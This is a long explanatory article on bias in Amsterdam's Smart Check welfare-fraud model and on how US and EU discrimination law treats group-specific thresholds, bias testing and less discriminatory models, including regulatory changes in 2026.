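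Part of the problem may be that the pilot had no clear comparison group. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, however, writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The journalists had detailed results for the pilot. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. But the staff could not exactly reproduce the city's earlier results for the reweighted model, and the differences were too large to be rounding errors.

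Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said more cautiously that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

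### Why the bias may have reversed

The model probably flagged too many people because its training data contained so many cases that merited investigation. Suppose such cases made up half of the training data but only 7% of real applications. If applicants otherwise resembled the training cases, a score of 56% would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. That might also have changed the gaps between groups, but a low threshold doesn't explain why those gaps reversed.

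Overcorrection is also an incomplete explanation. The developers reweighted by nationality, and before the pilot the new model treated the nationalities about equally but still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Something else must have later reversed the gap between the sexes.

Some of the difference between groups could be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22% difference between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the difference would be about 22%, but chance would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 293 women and 240 men, the difference would be about the same, but chance would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time. The margin of error for nationality could be even wider if one group was much smaller than the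 other.

The applicants may also have changed, since the pilot began a year after the first test period ended. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20% of applicants who have been on benefits before and 5% of everyone else. If 45% of the men and 30% of the women have been on benefits before, it wrongly flags about 12% of men and 9.5% of women. If the share among women then rises to 60%, the same model wrongly flags 14% of women, which reverses the gap.

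A fourth possibility is that staff judged flags differently for different groups. A false positive is a flag that an employee considers unfounded, and the city had admitted that this was subjective. In the pilot, the model's errors fell on Dutch people and women, as the caseworkers' errors had. If employees tended to find less wrong with those groups' applications once they looked closely, both the old process and the model would appear biased against them. To test this, the city could have asked several employees to judge the same applications without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them, and included some that neither had flagged.

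### The Participation Council's objection

The city consulted the people it planned to check. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. The Council objected to the use of age, which the developers then removed, but most of its objections would apply even to an unbiased model. It argued that analysing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also argued that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control.

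The 3% figure is consistent with the city's numbers. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing, so at most 3.5% of people had an investigation that found something. This low rate doesn't settle whether the check was proportionate, because the city would have examined the applications anyway, and an undetected mistake can leave someone with a large debt. Equal error rates would not answer the Council's question either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the group had wanted to know whether the system was to its advantage. De Koning doubts that the Council would ever have supported the system, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group.

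Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought Amsterdam had followed all the usual recommendations for responsible AI in pursuit of a fundamentally bad idea. He warned that correcting for nationality could still leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The pilot was far too small to rule this out, because splitting 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups averaging 67 people each. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

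The officials could reply that they had run a cautious experiment and stopped it when it failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by stopping, the city also chose to return to caseworkers, whose errors it had found to be biased too. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the Council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported Smart Check, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applications again.

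### Welfare algorithms since the pilot

Other Dutch municipalities still use algorithms. To find out how well these have been tested, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked ten municipalities for all their impact assessments and bias analyses. The group warns that outdated records can be as harmful as a bad model. Someone who once had too much money to qualify for welfare may have spent it since, and an algorithm using the old figure would wrongly count them as ineligible.

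Testing for bias can require sensitive data. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax office may use such data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. Another approach is to use a tool that searches for groups with unusual results without using data on anyone's ethnicity or nationality. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) applied such a tool to a system that checked grants for students living away from home.

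Elsewhere in Europe, independent tests of systems in use remain rare. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. Campaigners have taken the country's welfare authority to court over an algorithm they say discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, partly by gender and care obligations. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines five years of real decisions by a public employment system. It follows applicants through each stage of recruitment because a model's scores don't show what an agency does with them.

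The Dutch benefits agency UWV now faces similar questions about how it treats people already under suspicion. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis. The agency's board had held the analysis since December 2025. When journalists revealed it in October 2026, the social affairs minister called for a thorough investigation.

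## Whether the law allows a different threshold for each group

Unlike Amsterdam's reweighting, Hardt, Price and Srebro's method usually requires the decision-maker to know each applicant's group when deciding. In the United States, an employer or lender could be sued for discrimination for using the method, even if the aim was to remove discrimination.

### Two kinds of discrimination

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. Disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often. The company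 lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

The main federal law on employment discrimination is Title VII, enforced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. According to the EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, a case has up to three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, which could suit a model that combines hundreds of features.
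2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies have since 1978 used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. They treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose the 200 loan applicants from the first section were applying for jobs instead, and "would repay" meant "would do the job well".

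| Rule | Group A hired | Group B hired | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50% | 70% | 40% | 57% |
| One threshold of 70% | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Equal opportunity | 52.5% | 40% | 76% |
| Equalized odds | 54.5% | 45.5% | 83% |

Equal opportunity fails the test here. Good applicants have the same chance of being hired in both groups, but group A has more good applicants, so the employer still hires more people from group A. An employer could therefore satisfy Hardt's condition and still have to justify its model.

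The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If an employer passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 92%, which satisfies the rule, although the second group fails five times as often. With few applicants, chance alone can push the ratio below 80%. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the statistics can also support a claim of disparate treatment.

### Why the doctrine catches little

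Barocas and Selbst asked in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* how Title VII would apply to data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets. They described five ways it can disadvantage a group. An employer may choose a target that favours some groups, train on prejudiced or unrepresentative records, or use features too coarse to distinguish good applicants in one group. Useful features may also act as proxies for group membership. An employer that wants to discriminate can also do any of these things on purpose and use the model to conceal its intent.

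Only the last is clearly disparate treatment, and it is hard to prove. Workers have to challenge the others as disparate impact, and Barocas and Selbst expected most such challenges to fail at the second step. An employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts success at work, and data mining finds whatever predicts the target. If the target is supervisors' ratings and the supervisors are prejudiced, the model may still predict those ratings very well, and a worker would have to show that the ratings themselves were unsound.

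Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, were more optimistic. A court can rarely tell why a manager rejected someone, but an expert can rerun a model with different inputs, provided the law makes companies keep the data and the model. Such testing makes disparities easier to find but doesn't make them illegal.

Barocas and Selbst traced the difficulty to a conflict between two theories of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex. Under antisubordination, it should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down. A separate threshold for each group violates anticlassification but may serve antisubordination.

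### Separate cutoffs in hiring and credit

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores only against those of people from the same racial group, so two people with the same percentile could have different raw scores. Congress banned this in 1991. Title VII now forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

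That closely describes Hardt's method. An employer might argue that a model scoring résumés is not a "test", but the employer would still have to defend against a claim of disparate treatment. In the equalized-odds solution above, an applicant with a score of 60% is always hired if they belong to group B and never if they belong to group A. The rejected applicant would have a simple case, whichever group they belonged to. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. The ban on separate cutoffs doesn't cover age or disability, which fall under other laws.

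An employer also cannot defend itself merely by saying that it was avoiding disparate impact. New Haven tried this defense after it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable, and that it lacked that basis.

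Credit law is at least as restrictive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, bar lenders from considering race when they judge an application. Except for mortgages, lenders generally can't ask about race either. Special purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged groups, used to be a partial exception. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has barred for-profit lenders from defining such programmes by certain protected characteristics.

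Courts may be more tolerant of using sex to improve accuracy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to use a defendant's sex for this reason. That argument wouldn't help someone who wanted to equalize error rates even if it made predictions less accurate.

### Corrections that may be lawful

Some scholars think the law leaves more room than this suggests. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that paying attention to race while building a model is not automatically disparate treatment. In her view, a developer who replaces a label after finding that it is biased removes an unfair obstacle without giving anyone a preference. The Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to discard the results after candidates had studied for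 the exam and taken it.

Cofone proposes that developers alter the training data to prevent a disparate impact, because deleting race leaves its proxies in the data and keeping it lets the model discriminate directly. Amsterdam's reweighting is one such technique. Jason Bent goes further in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), arguing that existing law on voluntary affirmative action leaves room for race-aware fairness constraints.

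That last argument has become weaker. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers that follow the guidelines from now on can no longer defend themselves by saying they did so in good faith.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejects much of the rest. Its June opinion for the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), says that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is "altering racial balance". On that view, reweighting the data to raise one group's acceptance rate would be unlawful even though every applicant faces the same model. Kim and the Office therefore disagree about whether the developer's purpose is enough to make an action discriminatory, or whether a particular person must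 also have been treated differently because of race.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer can sometimes reduce a disparity without separate thresholds by building many models and choosing, from the most accurate, one with a smaller disparity. Equally accurate models can differ in this way because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Two models that each classify 80% of people correctly can disagree on as many as 40% of them. Small decisions during training, such as which features to include or which random numbers to start from, can determine which model the developer gets.

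In this made-up example, each group has 50 good and 50 bad applicants, and neither model uses group membership.

| | Model 1: group A | Model 1: group B | Model 2: group A | Model 2: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good applicants accepted | 45 | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| Bad applicants accepted | 10 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Acceptance rate | 55% | 35% | 53% | 43% |
| Mistakes | 15 | 25 | 19 | 21 |

Both models make 40 mistakes, but the ratio of acceptance rates is 64% for the first and 81% for the second. A worker could point to the second model at the third step of a lawsuit. The employer might reply that the second model accepts three more bad applicants, so the models are equally good only if accepting a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one.

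Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that companies should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they deploy a model, since outsiders rarely have the data to do it. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method for simple linear lending models that either finds a less discriminatory alternative or proves that none exists.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas describe three limits on the search for a less discriminatory model. With hindsight, someone can almost always find a better model for a fixed set of people, but it may not do better on new applicants. Finding the best model can also take an impractical amount of computing. A model that suits the company just as well may leave its customers worse off, for instance by lending to more people who will default.

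Base rates also limit how much a search can reduce the gap. If 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B are good applicants, even a perfect model has a 20-point gap in acceptance rates, and each mistake can reduce the gap by at most one point. A model with ten mistakes must therefore have a gap of at least ten points, while one with 40 mistakes could have none. This means a search can reduce the gap most when models are mediocre. Laufer and colleagues also found that search methods that need little computation often work well in practice, so these limits are not a reason for a company to skip the search.

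A company that chooses a model because its disparity is smaller is still acting on information about race. But the Office of Legal Counsel keeps the third step of a disparate-impact case, which requires comparing how the alternatives affect each group.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. "Equality of opportunity" here means treating individuals without regard to their group, not Hardt's condition. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). It directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it can't repeal a law. According to Seyfarth, the EEOC had planned to focus on AI in hiring, and the order makes it difficult to pursue cases over tools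 that discriminate unintentionally. A letter from Scott (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites a September 2025 report that the agency would close workers' disparate-impact complaints.

In credit, the change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). As recently as January 2025, the Bureau reported that it had told lenders to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their scoring models. It now holds that the credit law doesn't cover disparate impact. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the Bureau reasons that the law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes, and that these words don't refer to an action's effects.

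Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center said the rule gutted core protections. Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mortgage lenders also remain exposed under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. The housing department has proposed dropping parts of its disparate-impact rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

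In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 would change all three steps of a case:

- The worker must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must include specific facts about this from the start of the lawsuit.
- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
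- The worker's alternative must be equally effective, taking its cost into account.

Barocas and Selbst had feared that courts would accept almost any model that predicted its target. The opinion asks even less of employers.

The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will turn to racial quotas. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose probable intentional discrimination. Supporters of the Office's position also complain that enforcement is inconsistent. The America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law* (2026) points out that the EEOC never challenged the spread of degree requirements, which produce large racial disparities.

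Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts, and Title VII still lets workers sue. The disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, don't depend on the EEOC. An employer that stopped testing its software because the government had lost interest could still lose such a case.

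The EEOC has continued to withdraw its guidance. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that in October the agency rescinded its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records. It also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency planned a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that this would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. According to the latest report, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the plan had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's rule of thumb but would not change the three steps in Title VII.

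### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops compulsory impact assessments, which lawmakers had come to see as overregulation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Instead, it gives people information and certain rights when software "materially influences" an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027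 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Such a notice can help someone correct a mistake in their own record. They can't learn from it whether the model rejects good applicants from their group more often, because that requires data about other applicants. The law does bar contracts that make one party pay for another's discriminatory use of the software, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

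### The European rules

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. "Necessary" is a much stricter test than "convenient" or "helpful", the words used in the American opinion.

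Separate thresholds could count as direct discrimination, which is usually harder to justify than indirect discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics supported the difference. EU law allows "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. A separate threshold would also apply automatically.

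Europe has moved in the opposite direction from the US, giving companies more freedom to test for bias. Its data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and welfare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends the exception to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may process sensitive data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to cause discrimination or other serious harm.

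The conditions suit testing and retraining better than they suit Hardt's method. An organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and keep the data from other parties, which could make independent audits difficult. A bank could use ethnicity to find a gap and retrain its model, but separate thresholds would require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the bank used them. Permission to process the data also doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination.

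The obligation to look for bias takes effect later than the permission. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for likely biases and take steps to prevent them, but the amendment postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, welfare and most other listed uses. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

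The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Digital rights groups had opposed the wider package of changes as a retreat from fundamental rights. Indirect discrimination remains illegal in the meantime, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may have to bring a case before anyone is required to test the model.
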